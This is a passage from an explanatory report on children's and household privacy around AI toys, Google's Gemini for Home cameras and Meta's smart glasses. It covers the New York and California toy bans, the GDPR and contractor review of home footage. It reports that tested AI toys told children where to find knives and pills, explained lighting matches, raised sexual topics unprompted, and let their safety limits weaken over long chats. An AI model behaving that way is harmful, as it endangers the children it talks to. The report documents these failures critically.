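Parents who want to check what the toy has been saying need actual transcripts, because a summary could leave out the one bad answer. They need only recent ones, since a parent who looks at all will probably do so within a few weeks and can save anything worth keeping. The company could encrypt the transcripts so that only the parent's phone can open them, although it would then be unable to help a parent who lost the phone. Parental review also reduces the privacy of the child, who may not expect her parents to read what she told a toy.

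Safety checks are the best argument for keeping whole conversations. According to the committee's analysis, in 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four AI toys, three of which relied on some version of ChatGPT. A teddy bear called Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and brought up sexual topics on its own. Hughes (2026) writes in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that PIRG's later report found that toys' safety limits weakened the longer a child talked. An engineer could not detect this weakening by reading isolated sentences.

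Even so, PIRG's testers found these failures by talking to the toys, without using any child's stored conversations. A manufacturer can do the same before it sells a toy. Once the toy is in use, a filter can check each reply before the toy speaks it, which requires only the conversation in progress. If the filter catches something, the company has good reason to keep that exchange and what led up to it, without the child's profile, until it has fixed the problem, which might take some weeks. A remark that suggests abuse could justify keeping an exchange for longer, but forwarding it automatically to a parent would be unwise.

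By this reasoning, Bondu could have offered much the same toy while storing only short notes on each child, a few weeks of transcripts that only parents could open, and a small file of flagged exchanges. Nobody has published a test of how much worse the toy would be. Children might notice some loss of detail, and with fewer real conversations to examine, the company might take longer to discover failures that its testers had not thought of.

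### What families understand about toys that listen

Most research with families predates toys that run on language models. For *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds and colleagues (2017) interviewed parents and children in pairs and had them interact with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a toy dinosaur that answered questions. The children often did not know that other people might be able to hear what they said to the toy. Parents had privacy concerns and ideas about the controls they wanted, and some compared the toys with assistants their children already used, such as Siri and Alexa. Researchers can use in-depth interviews like these to describe a misunderstanding, but not to estimate how common it is.

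The finding about children matters a good deal for Bondu because a young child who talks to a teddy bear may think that only the bear is listening. An adult who types into a chatbot can at least learn that a company stores the text, but a young child will not read the privacy policy. Her parents give the legally required consent on her behalf, without her knowing that the company stores what she says.

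In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation*, Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019) compared parents' privacy norms with COPPA's requirements. Using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, they described 1,056 information flows from smart toys, varying details such as the toy, the type of information and the condition under which it was shared. They then asked 195 American parents to rate how acceptable the flows were. The ratings generally agreed with the law, in that parents were more comfortable with flows that met its conditions. But acceptability also varied with the toy, the type of information and the parent's age, which a single set of legal rules may not capture.

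This is good evidence that COPPA is roughly in line with what parents want, but weaker evidence about a toy like Bondu, because the parents judged one flow of information at a time. A parent might accept that a toy separately sends the manufacturer a child's question, birthday and favourite animal, and still object to a file that combines all three with a year of conversations. The survey also measured only parents' norms, not children's.

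More recent work has mostly tested the toys themselves. PIRG examined seven for its 2026 report, and its concerns included active microphones and cameras, weak parental controls and games that encouraged children to keep playing. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) relays PIRG's verdict that Curio's Grok, a plush rocket, had strong guardrails against harmful talk, but "if it's on, it's listening to everything said around it". A toy can therefore guard well against harmful talk and still protect privacy poorly. According to Malwarebytes, Bondu described 18 months of work on its toy's behaviour in its safety claims but did not mention security or privacy.

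Another company besides Bondu exposed children's data that winter. According to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), two US senators found a public website in February where visitors could download thousands of pieces of data about particular children's interactions with Miko, a popular AI robot.

### The bans in New York and California

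By the end of 2026, New York and California had decided to stop sales of such toys for several years. The text of New York's measure is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces California's.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 24 November 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| In force | 22 February 2027, for five years | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
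| Toys covered | Toys for children aged 12 and under that include an "AI companion" | Toys for children under 16 that include a "companion chatbot" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day per violation, with no need to prove injury | Lawsuits by people who have suffered injury |
| Rules on collecting or keeping data | None | None |

Harmful talk and emotional attachment were the main concerns in both states. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she listed three dangers: inappropriate conversations, manipulation of children's feelings, and risks to privacy. Hughes reports that at her news conference Hochul warned parents about toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and using explicit language. The statement from the bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, is mostly about attachment, social development and dangerous answers. In its one paragraph on privacy,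 he objects that toys record background conversations between family members and that some companies share the data with outsiders for analytics and advertising.

Privacy played an even smaller part in California. The Assembly committee that analysed the bill has privacy in its name, but its analysis mentions the subject only in passing. The committee recalled the concerns about Hello Barbie and wrote that the doll "in no way rivals the potential dangers" of toys with chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, gave the committee examples of explicit advice and of a teenager's suicide after a relationship with a chatbot. In his office's *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*, he did say that AI toys "erode privacy", citing a report by the campaign group Common Sense Media.

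The original New York bill, as the State Senate published it, ordered several agencies to study chatbot toys, including privacy controls, limits on data collection and the display of a child's conversation history to parents. The successive versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) show that the sponsors later removed the study. Gounardes's statement of June 2026 still described a task force that would examine the risks during the ban, but the text that the Senate passed does not create one.

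#### Objections from the industry

The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and prefers a study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). It is also writing its own safety guidelines for AI toys. A study would help settle what data these toys need, and New York's law is harder to defend without one because legislators justified the pause as time for experts to investigate. The association's argument is weaker as a case for selling the toys in the meantime, since two exposures of children's data within about two months suggest that at least some manufacturers were not ready to store it safely.

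Other objections concerned the bill's drafting and had little to do with privacy. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against excessive litigation, told the committee that the definition of a toy was too broad and would invite lawsuits. Legislators later lowered the age limit from 18 to 16 and confined the ban to physical products. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition.

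#### What the bans leave in place

Both laws apply to making and selling toys, not to running the service behind them. A ban is in one sense the most complete form of data minimisation, because a toy that is never sold collects no data. But if Nell lived in New York and already had a Bondu, the company could keep talking to her through the toy and storing her answers after February 2027. Neither law requires a company to delete conversations it already holds.

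California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability "to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and New York's definition, borrowed from an earlier state law, also refers to retaining information from previous sessions. A company could therefore reasonably argue that the bans don't cover a toy that forgets each conversation when it ends. Legislators seem to have included memory in the definition because it makes children attached to a toy, but memory also requires the company to keep a record of what children say.

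California's definition excludes a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant if it does not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response. An older Echo would easily qualify for this exclusion. An assistant that remembers each family member might not, but even then the toy ban would apply only if its maker had designed or marketed it for children's play.

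## Gemini for Home and cameras that describe the family's day

Google began offering Gemini for Home, its household assistant, in October 2025. In the launch post, *Gemini for Home*, Google wrote that its cameras would move from "simply alerting and recording to interpreting and understanding". A child can now end up in a written record by walking past a camera, whereas she has to talk to an Echo or a Bondu toy before the company behind it receives anything she says.

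### From a movement to a sentence

According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a Nest camera or doorbell records an event when its software detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. An AI model then writes a short and a long description of the clip. The description might be "dog barking and digging in garden", where an older camera would have labelled the clip "animal detected". The user receives the short version as a phone notification. Every evening the app also sends a Home Brief, a written summary of what the cameras recorded that day.

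Users can search past events by typing a question, such as "When did the dog walker come by?", or by asking a speaker aloud. Since June, subscribers in every supported country have also been able to ask about the live picture ("Are the garbage cans out front?"), according to release notes from Google (2026). These features come with the more expensive of Google's two subscription plans, which costs $20 a month in the United States. The help page lists 20 countries where they are available.

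The software takes names from an optional feature called Familiar Faces, in which the user builds a library of labelled faces. A Google advertisement shows the alert "Alex holding flowers" and a daily summary in which Diana walked by and Sergei walked a dog. Since May 2026 the assistant has also used facts that users choose to save, so a parent who has saved the nanny's name can ask when the nanny came home. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that in June Google began using clothing and "other signals" to identify people whose faces the camera can't see.

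### The limits Google sets

The software describes only nine kinds of sound: a doorbell, a dog barking, footsteps, breaking glass, banging or crashing, sirens, thuds, gunshots, and screaming or crying. It does not describe speech, so if Ruth and Owen, the parents in the invented family, had a Nest camera in their kitchen, the Home Brief could not report that they had argued about money or that Nell was upset about reading aloud.

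It could still report that somebody screamed or cried. The limit also applies only to the description. If Owen has switched on audio recording, the clip contains every word, and the description helps him find the clip. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of asking when glass broke in the hallway and then opening the matching recording. Owen could search for crying in the same way and listen to what Nell had said.

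Google also restricts the camera features to adult administrators of the home. This stops a child from reading a diary of her parents' movements in the app, but it leaves out everyone else whom the camera films. If Owen is the only administrator, Ruth can't read the descriptions in the app or turn them off, and neither can Piotr, the neighbour. (Nannies and cleaners are in a weaker position still, because the person who controls the camera also pays them.)

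The rule is looser for questions asked aloud. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that whoever manages the household can limit voice searches of video history to people whose voices the system recognises, or open them to anyone, including guests and children. Opening them would put Ruth on a more equal footing with Owen, but it would also let a babysitter ask what time Ruth got home last night.

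One adult accepts the terms for the whole household. Google says in its privacy hub for home devices that this acceptance covers "all current and future devices and users in the home", and advises the adult to discuss it with everyone else there, including children and guests. It also tells owners that, depending on where they live, they may have to put up a notice or get visitors' consent before scanning their faces. That leaves owners responsible for following laws they may not know, and asking a neighbour for consent at the door is awkward.

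### Retention, human review and training

Google limits how long it keeps video, unlike Amazon, which by default kept children's Alexa recordings forever. Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* gives the limit for users who don't pay, and Google publishes the limits for paying users.

| Data | How long Google keeps them |
|---|---|
| Video of events, no subscription | 6 hours |
| Video of events, Standard plan | 30 days |
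| Video of events, Advanced plan | 60 days |
| Continuous video, an option on the Advanced plan | 10 days |
| An adult's requests to the voice assistant | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |

If a user turns off the setting that saves voice requests, Google still keeps them for up to 24 hours. The privacy hub doesn't give a separate retention period for the descriptions and daily briefs, so a household can't be sure when a particular one will be deleted. They are probably deleted along with the video, since Google's release notes warn that subscribers whose payments lapse could lose video history, familiar faces and descriptions together.

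Human reviewers may read and annotate people's interactions with the assistant. Google says it does not show reviewers video or audio recordings, or use those recordings to improve its models, unless the user separately agrees to share them. This restriction addresses the worst form of exposure, a stranger watching the family at home, but it requires agreement only from the user, not from everyone in the recording. Users can send Google a clip to report a bad description and can let the company train its models on it. Owen might do this because the software had called the dog a cat, and the clip would also show Ruth.

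Text gets less protection than video. Google uses saved voice requests to develop its services, including training AI models. It blocks this for guests and for children below the age of consent, and switches it off by default for older teenagers. These safeguards apply to a child's own requests, but not to an adult's questions about a child. If Owen asks "Did Nell come home late again?", Google treats the question as his data and by default keeps it for 18 months.

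In its privacy commitment for home devices, Google promises to keep video footage and audio recordings separate from advertising.

### What the tests found

Gizmodo's reviewer pointed a 2025 Nest camera at his back yard for a week. Searches for "person carrying a box" and "me in a hat" found the right clips. Notifications were generally right that a person or an animal was there, but often wrong about the details. He was notified that someone had left the house when he had only opened the door to let the dogs out, and the notifications repeatedly confused dogs with cats.

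The Home Brief did worse. It once correctly described him carrying an Amazon package in the garage but wrongly added that he put the box down. On another day, almost every sentence in the brief was wrong.

| In the Home Brief | What had happened |
|---|---|
| A black cat ran to the house and sat by the door | The animal was the reviewer's dog |
| "Several" and "various" dogs walked along the path | There were two dogs |
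| A person in a teal jacket left, and someone with a backpack came in | They were the same person |
| A person carrying a box sat down to look into it | The reviewer was taking out the rubbish and never sat down |

Some of these mistakes happened because the software didn't recognise the same dog or person in separate clips. It treated each reappearance as a new dog or person, which made an ordinary day at home read like an invasion. The description of a person sitting down to look into a box is harder to explain, because nothing like that happened.

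Another journalist had better results. For SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, the tester asked whether any packages had arrived and when someone had last walked the dog, and found that "the error rate was mercifully low". The two reviews are compatible, because a question about a package has few possible answers and requires only one relevant clip, whereas to summarise a day the software must identify everyone and work out how dozens of clips fit together. Each review covers a single home, though, and neither journalist counted errors systematically.

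#### Accuracy in 2026

Google has worked on many of these faults. In December 2025 it announced improvements in telling cats from dogs at a distance, identifying animals' colours, and describing people whose faces the camera had missed. In April 2026 it removed clutter from the descriptions, and in June it let users register their pets by name to reduce misidentification. By November it had made the boundaries of Activity Zones, the areas of the picture where movement triggers an alert, more precise to cut false alarms on its newest wired cameras.

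The descriptions have therefore probably improved, but Google's release notes give no error rates from before or after the changes. Complaints continued in 2026. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relayed one Australian user's list of mistakes, which included reports of raccoons, although Australia has none. The list shows that errors still happened, but not how often, because people rarely post about correct descriptions.

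Several of the fixes give Google more information about the household, including an updated library of faces, the clothes people wear and the nanny's name. The adequacy requirement can justify some of that extra collection, but the poor results come from the decision to narrate the whole day. Data about what Ruth is wearing doesn't make a package alert more accurate, for example.

### False sentences about real people

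Describing a dog as a cat is harmless, but identifying people by their clothing can cause more serious mistakes. Suppose Nell is at an extra reading lesson that she has asked her mother to keep quiet about. At twenty to four, another girl from Nell's school, in uniform and with her hood up, comes to the door, finds nobody in and leaves with an older boy. The software could mistake her for Nell because of her coat and write that Nell came home and went out again with a boy.

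The false sentence can invade Nell's privacy even though it reveals nothing true about her. Owen will read it as an observation of his daughter and want an explanation. To clear herself, Nell has to tell him where she really was, which she was trying to keep private. An alert that a person was at the door would not have caused this problem. The false sentence also stays under her name in a searchable record, and it can come up again after months of suspicion if Owen has copied it or remembers it.

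Google's help page has instructions for rating a description with a thumb up or down and adding a comment, which may improve later descriptions, but none for correcting the description. Nell couldn't rate it anyway, because she isn't an administrator. Her best evidence is the clip, which is kept for at most 60 days.

### Does a broad purpose defeat minimisation?

Before the launch, Kattukaran (2024), in *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*, told customers "The sky's the limit for what you can ask". He was a senior director of product management for Google Home. If a company takes that as its purpose, it can build an argument for keeping everything:

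1. A company may process the personal data that are necessary for its stated purpose.
2. The purpose of this product is to answer whatever the household asks about its home.
3. Nobody can predict what the household will ask.
4. Any stretch of footage might contain the answer to some question.
5. Footage that might contain an answer is necessary.
6. All the footage is therefore necessary, and data minimisation excludes none of it.

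Google has not made this argument, and it doesn't act as if it needs everything, since it deletes video after 60 days and leaves speech out of its descriptions. But the argument matters because each step looks reasonable and any company selling an assistant that answers open questions could use it. The third and fourth premises are true, but the second and fifth can be disputed.

The second premise is too vague for the GDPR, since "answering any question about the home" is hardly more specific than "improving user experience", which European regulators rejected. A company could instead list fifty precise purposes, from finding parcels to checking on pets, that together require almost the same footage, but a regulator could then ask what footage each purpose requires. The fifth premise is even weaker because it treats data as necessary on the grounds that they might be useful, which the GDPR's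 necessity requirement is meant to prevent.

The GDPR requires companies to set their products so that, by default, they process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose. Google meets part of this standard, since an administrator has to turn the camera features on and can choose which cameras to include. Once the features are on, a user can silence notifications about the Home Brief, a daily account of the family, but can stop Google producing it only by turning off the AI features on every camera. That also ends the descriptions and the search, so someone who wants only to find parcels has to accept the Home Brief too.

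The remaining option is to limit collection by room and by event. The simplest and most reliable limit is to leave the bedroom without a camera. Activity Zones are less effective because they determine which movements matter but leave the rest of the picture visible. Gizmodo's reviewer noted that the camera has no option to black out part of the image, such as a neighbour's house. With continuous recording switched on, he could also search footage that had never triggered an event, which he considered the best part of the service. However, continuous recording reduces privacy because collection is no longer limited to events.

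#### A burglar, a dog and the children

A burglar alert needs a camera at each outside door, running while nobody is home, and a clip long enough to show the police. It doesn't need names, a daily summary or footage of the kitchen at dinner. Google's app already lets users choose different settings for each camera when the family is out. All three replies work here, and the log has to record almost nothing about the family's life.

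Checking on a dog is also a specific purpose. Google suggests the question "Did the dog go on the couch today?", which one camera can answer with a yes and a time. The family could delete the clips the same evening. But people sit on couches too, so a camera that records only when it detects an animal will still film Owen asleep beside the dog. The software could leave him out of the description, and a camera that analysed its footage at home would not have to send his picture anywhere. Gizmodo mentions that Reolink, a rival manufacturer, offers a free search feature that runs on the device.

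"What did the children do today?" is a much harder case. The question is specific about the people and the period, but a full answer requires cameras running all day in every room the children use, and software that can tell one child from another. If the purpose is accepted, a rule limiting collection to what is necessary would therefore permit nearly everything. Better defaults would only make the parents turn on this recording deliberately. Leaving out a room would make the answer incomplete, and the parents might well respond by adding a camera.

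The purpose itself can also be questioned. Parents of a toddler have good reasons to want a full account of the day from whoever was looking after him, but a fifteen-year-old can reasonably expect that nobody will compile one. Parents may also want less than they ask for. Google's launch post suggests the question "What time did the kids get home?", and Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes "what time did Olivia come home?" Either question can be answered with just a name and a time recorded at the front door.

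The broad-purpose argument therefore fails for cameras meant to detect burglars and mostly fails for those meant to monitor dogs, because people can describe the relevant event in advance. It holds, or nearly holds, when the purpose is to know how a person spent the day.

### Police and courts

Anyone who obtains a court order could get access to footage that a family keeps to look for parcels. Google's general privacy policy allows the company to disclose users' data in response to enforceable legal requests.

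The best-known early dispute over such records involved an Amazon speaker. In November 2015, Victor Collins was found dead in a hot tub at James Bates's house in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder and served Amazon with a warrant for recordings from his Echo. Amazon fought the demand in early 2017, arguing that the First Amendment protected people's requests to Alexa and its answers. No judge ruled on this argument because Bates agreed to let Amazon release the recordings. Prosecutors dropped the case later that year, saying the evidence had more than one reasonable explanation.

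In *Arkansas v. Bates* the police wanted audio from around one night, and somebody had to listen to it. Written descriptions would make much wider requests practical. An investigator could ask for every event in the past 60 days that mentions a particular visitor and read the results quickly. Judges can refuse requests that go too far, but only if those requests come before them, and Owen could hand over his own archive without a court order.

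The same records could matter in a family court. If Ruth and Owen separated and disagreed about who should look after Nell, two months of daily briefs would show who came home late and who did the school run. Owen could search them from his phone for evenings that helped his case, while Ruth might have to ask her lawyer to demand a copy. A brief that split one person into two, as Gizmodo's did, could also report her brother's visit as a visit from two strange men. The clip would settle the matter, but Google would normally have deleted it by the time a court heard the case, leaving only what Owen had chosen to save.

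Archived video can also protect people by clearing someone of a false accusation or showing an assault that the victim could not otherwise prove. If Google deleted video after three days, the police and Owen would have far less to search, but the recording would be gone by the time a victim came forward a week later.

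## Meta's smart glasses and the workers who label home footage

Google says its reviewers see home video only if the user separately agrees to share it. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported a looser arrangement at Meta. Workers for a contractor in Nairobi told the reporters they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses.

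Meta sells the glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They have a camera, microphones and a connection to Meta AI, an assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Worldwide sales passed seven million pairs in 2025, according to MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, a legal analysis of the case. Because the camera moves with the wearer, it can record in rooms where a family might choose not to install a fixed camera, such as a bedroom.

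### What a labelling task involves

Owen, the father in the invented family, wears the glasses in the kitchen and asks what is wrong with the basil on the windowsill. The glasses send his question and a picture to Meta's servers, where a model generates the reply that the plant needs water. The picture also shows Ruth, a credit card bill and Nell in her pyjamas. If Meta selects the picture for training, software is supposed to blur the faces before it goes to a contractor. An annotator there outlines and labels each object ("plant", "paper", "woman", "child"). Another may read a transcript of the exchange and mark whether the assistant answered correctly.

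Until the spring of 2026, staff at the contractor Sama annotated video, images and speech for Meta's glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

Training software compares the model's guess with the label, which serves as the correct answer, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model gets better at identifying what is in new pictures. A model can't reliably supply all the labels itself, because if it mistakes basil for mint, it will also label the training picture "mint". Meta also has a reason to want pictures from real homes, which are more cluttered and worse lit than most photographs on the web.

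Software now does part of the labelling. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes how Meta trained SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images and video. Other AI models proposed outlines of the objects, and human and AI annotators then checked and corrected them. This speeds up annotation, but it may leave people with the pictures that software labels least accurately, such as dark or blurry ones.

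### What the workers said they saw

According to passages from the investigation in Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*, the clips appeared to come from ordinary Western homes, and the workers felt uncomfortable going to work. They described people walking naked out of bathrooms, bank cards filmed by accident, and people watching pornography with the glasses on. The transcripts they checked included conversations about crimes, protests and sex.

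One worker had to label footage of a woman undressing in front of glasses that her partner had left on a bedside table. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes another worker, who doubted that people in the bathroom clips knew about the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

Meta says it filters footage before contractors see it, and former employees in the United States told the newspapers that software blurs faces automatically. The workers said the blurring sometimes failed, and a former Meta employee said the algorithms miss some faces and bodies, especially in difficult light. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* states that nobody anonymised the footage, but this conflicts with the newspapers' account of imperfect blurring, which is better supported. Even perfect face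 blurring would leave voices, naked bodies, bank cards and recognisable living rooms in the footage.

Meta acknowledges that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant, and it is no longer disputed that Sama did this work. The claims about what the clips showed and about failures in the blurring rest on testimony. Sama banned personal phones from its offices and required staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, so workers would have struggled to bring out proof. But several workers gave similar descriptions, and a former Meta insider supported what they said about faces. Together, these accounts are fairly strong evidence that intimate footage reached Nairobi, but they don't establish how much of the footage was intimate or how often the blurring failed. The American lawsuit adds little evidence, since the first complaint cited the Swedish investigation as its only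 journalistic source.

### What the wearers had agreed to

Published accounts of Meta's terms conflict. Gioino writes that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Swedish reporters found that the assistant had to process voice, text, images and sometimes video to work, and that users could not turn this processing off. They also found that Meta could pass the material on. Pixel Envy adds that Meta's optional setting for sharing extra data expressly excludes photos and videos. If so, a wearer who refused the optional sharing could still have a picture reviewed because he had asked the assistant about it.

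Meta's terms state that its review of conversations with the assistant "can be automated or manual". The privacy policy that MediaLaws quotes also mentions "trained reviewers" and outside vendors, but only in a passage about voice services, which doesn't cover images or video and gives no retention period. If Owen had read that passage, he would have learned that somebody might listen to his question about the basil, but not that somebody might also look at his kitchen.

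Meta responds that contractors review only content that users choose to share, according to *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026). This is accurate if asking the assistant a question counts as choosing to share the picture, but it poorly describes a clip filmed from a bedside table. It remains unclear how that clip entered the system. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, suggested that users may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant.

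In September a Meta spokesperson told Hong (2026, *'Feeding the beast'*) that the company's human review "works the same way as many other companies". Human review is common, but a company can ask for separate agreement first, as Google's rule for home video shows.

None of these terms involve the other people in the footage. A small light on the frame comes on when the camera is recording, so Ruth might notice that Owen is filming, but she wouldn't know from the light that a stranger may later label what she was doing.

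### The lawsuit, the inquiries and the end of Sama

Two buyers sued Meta and Luxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, in a California federal court on 4 March 2026 over advertisements that called the glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Their complaint was more about consumer protection than privacy. They said that false advertising had persuaded them to buy the glasses, that Meta had not properly disclosed the human review, and that anyone who refused to send data was left with an expensive pair of ordinary sunglasses. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks later, raised the number of named plaintiffs to 19 and added claims that Meta had intercepted users' private moments without consent.

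A buyer who wins a false-advertising claim might get some money back, but such a claim doesn't help the woman in the bedroom, who may have bought nothing and seen no advertisement. On 31 August the lawyers amended the complaint again to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let Meta store the recording, combine it with others and have people overseas inspect it. This argument is close to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, because it treats consent to one flow of information as limited to that flow. Meta denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

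In a related suit, *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* (2026), the plaintiff says that Meta also deprived wearers' children of their privacy. In another, *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs sued Sama as well as Meta and Luxottica.

Regulators have made less visible progress. The UK's ICO called the Swedish report "concerning", and both it and the Irish regulator wrote to Meta in early March. On 30 March the ICO refused to release its correspondence with Meta about the glasses, according to *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), an entry in its public log of information requests. Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation after a petition from The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, and promised to publish the findings, according to The Standard's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*. Neither the British nor the Kenyan regulator is known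 to have announced a conclusion. Reuters' *Advocacy group files criminal complaint against Meta & retailers over AI glasses* (2026) reported that a German advocacy group filed a criminal complaint in August against Meta and retailers of the glasses.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, and on 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Most of them worked on the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Next Web reports that they had six days' notice.

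Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but did not say which ones. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failing. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing workers for speaking out. The timing is consistent with his accusation, but also with Meta dropping a supplier that had become an embarrassment. Whatever the motive, annotators elsewhere have learned that they can lose their jobs for reporting what they see, which makes the people in the footage less likely to hear about it.

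By November, Sama was closing. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported from a letter to creditors that it was selling its assets. European law says that contracts like this one must require the contractor to delete or return personal data when the work ends. That duty matters more when the contractor is closing, because afterwards there may be nobody to hold responsible for a copy that was overlooked.

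### Is training compatible with answering a question?

Owen gave Meta the picture to find out about his basil. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that wants to reuse data for another purpose without fresh consent must usually check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account five considerations listed in Article 6(4).

| Consideration | Owen's picture |
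|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Training may improve later answers, but Meta had already answered this question |
| Context of collection | Owen was talking to a machine in his own kitchen; Ruth and Nell had no dealings with Meta |
| Nature of the data | The inside of a home, a child and a credit card bill |
| Consequences for people | A stranger sees the picture, and the model keeps what it learned from it |
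| Safeguards | Blurring that sometimes fails; rules against phones in the contractor's office |

Only the link between the purposes clearly favours Meta. Sending an engineer the text of a question because the assistant misunderstood it would probably pass the test, but sending an outside annotator an unedited picture of the family probably would not.

Meta could try to avoid the test by arguing that training was one of its purposes from the start. Its policy says that it uses voice interactions to "improve, troubleshoot, and train" its products. Biega and Finck doubt that naming purposes restrains companies much, but a purpose must at least be explicit, and a passage about voice only weakly supports training on pictures.

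Data minimisation would still apply if Meta properly stated its training purpose. To teach a model about basil, Meta needs only the part of the picture that shows the plant. To train a model to handle cluttered kitchens, it needs some pictures of whole kitchens, but software could remove the people from most of them. After the assistant answers a question, Meta could also show Owen the picture and ask, "May we keep this picture to improve the assistant?" Fewer people would agree, and those who did might have unusually tidy homes, so the training data would be somewhat less representative. Ruth would still depend on Owen's judgement, but someone in the family would have looked at the picture before Meta kept it for training.

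### The legal bases available in Europe

Besides a purpose, a company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Three are plausible here.

A contract with Owen can justify the processing needed to answer him. It is a weak basis for training, because training wasn't needed to answer him. The contract also can't bind Ruth.

Sardeli argues that training should require explicit consent, and that in practice users lose control of their data once a model has learned from it. Owen can consent for himself, and he and Ruth can decide for Nell, but he can't consent for a neighbour.

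Large AI companies generally prefer the remaining basis, legitimate interests. A company may use this basis if it needs the data for a genuine interest that isn't outweighed by the interests of the people concerned, especially children. Meta relies on it in Europe to train AI on users' data, and noyb complained about this to 11 national regulators. In a joint opinion in December 2024, European regulators accepted that legitimate interests can support AI development, depending on the case and on what people could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram.

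That ruling is of limited help with the glasses, because someone undressing at home doesn't expect to be seen by strangers, unlike someone who publishes a post. Article 9 is a further obstacle because it protects information about a person's health or sex life more strictly, and legitimate interests alone don't justify using such information.

Sending the footage to Kenya requires its own justification. The EU has not recognised Kenyan law as giving adequate protection, and talks on recognising it began only in May 2024. Companies can still transfer data under standard contract terms, but Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish regulator, told the newspapers that European protections must then extend to the subcontractor. It is also unclear whether footage from European users reached Nairobi, and Sardeli prefaced her criticism with "If this happens in Europe".

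#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may use legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and running AI systems, unless people's own interests outweigh the company's or another law requires consent. Companies relying on this basis would have to minimise the data they select for training and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate amendment would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if removing it took disproportionate effort.

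The right to object to how footage from the glasses is used would help Owen somewhat, but it would do almost nothing for Ruth, who can't object to the use of a picture she doesn't know about. The exception for leftover sensitive data could matter more. A company that collects millions of clips from homes will inevitably collect some nudity, and it could argue that finding all of it would be too much work. That argument would be weaker if its own annotators had already labelled the clips.

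In a written question, members of the European Parliament (2026) asked the European Commission what it would do about Meta's glasses and raised the Commission's proposals to ease the rules on AI training. The proposals can't become law unless the Parliament and the member states' governments agree to them. Until an amendment takes effect, the present GDPR applies.

### The Roomba images

Footage from an annotation project had already leaked in 2020. Eileen Guo reported the leak in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (*MIT Technology Review*, December 2022), after obtaining 15 screenshots that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken inside homes. One series showed a young woman on the toilet. Another picture showed a child of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, face clearly visible.

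The manufacturer, iRobot, wanted its vacuums to recognise furniture and other obstacles, so it sent pictures to Scale AI, which distributes labelling work to contractors around the world. Gig workers in Venezuela posted some of the pictures in private Facebook and Discord groups where they discussed their work. iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures and said it had shared more than two million images with Scale AI.

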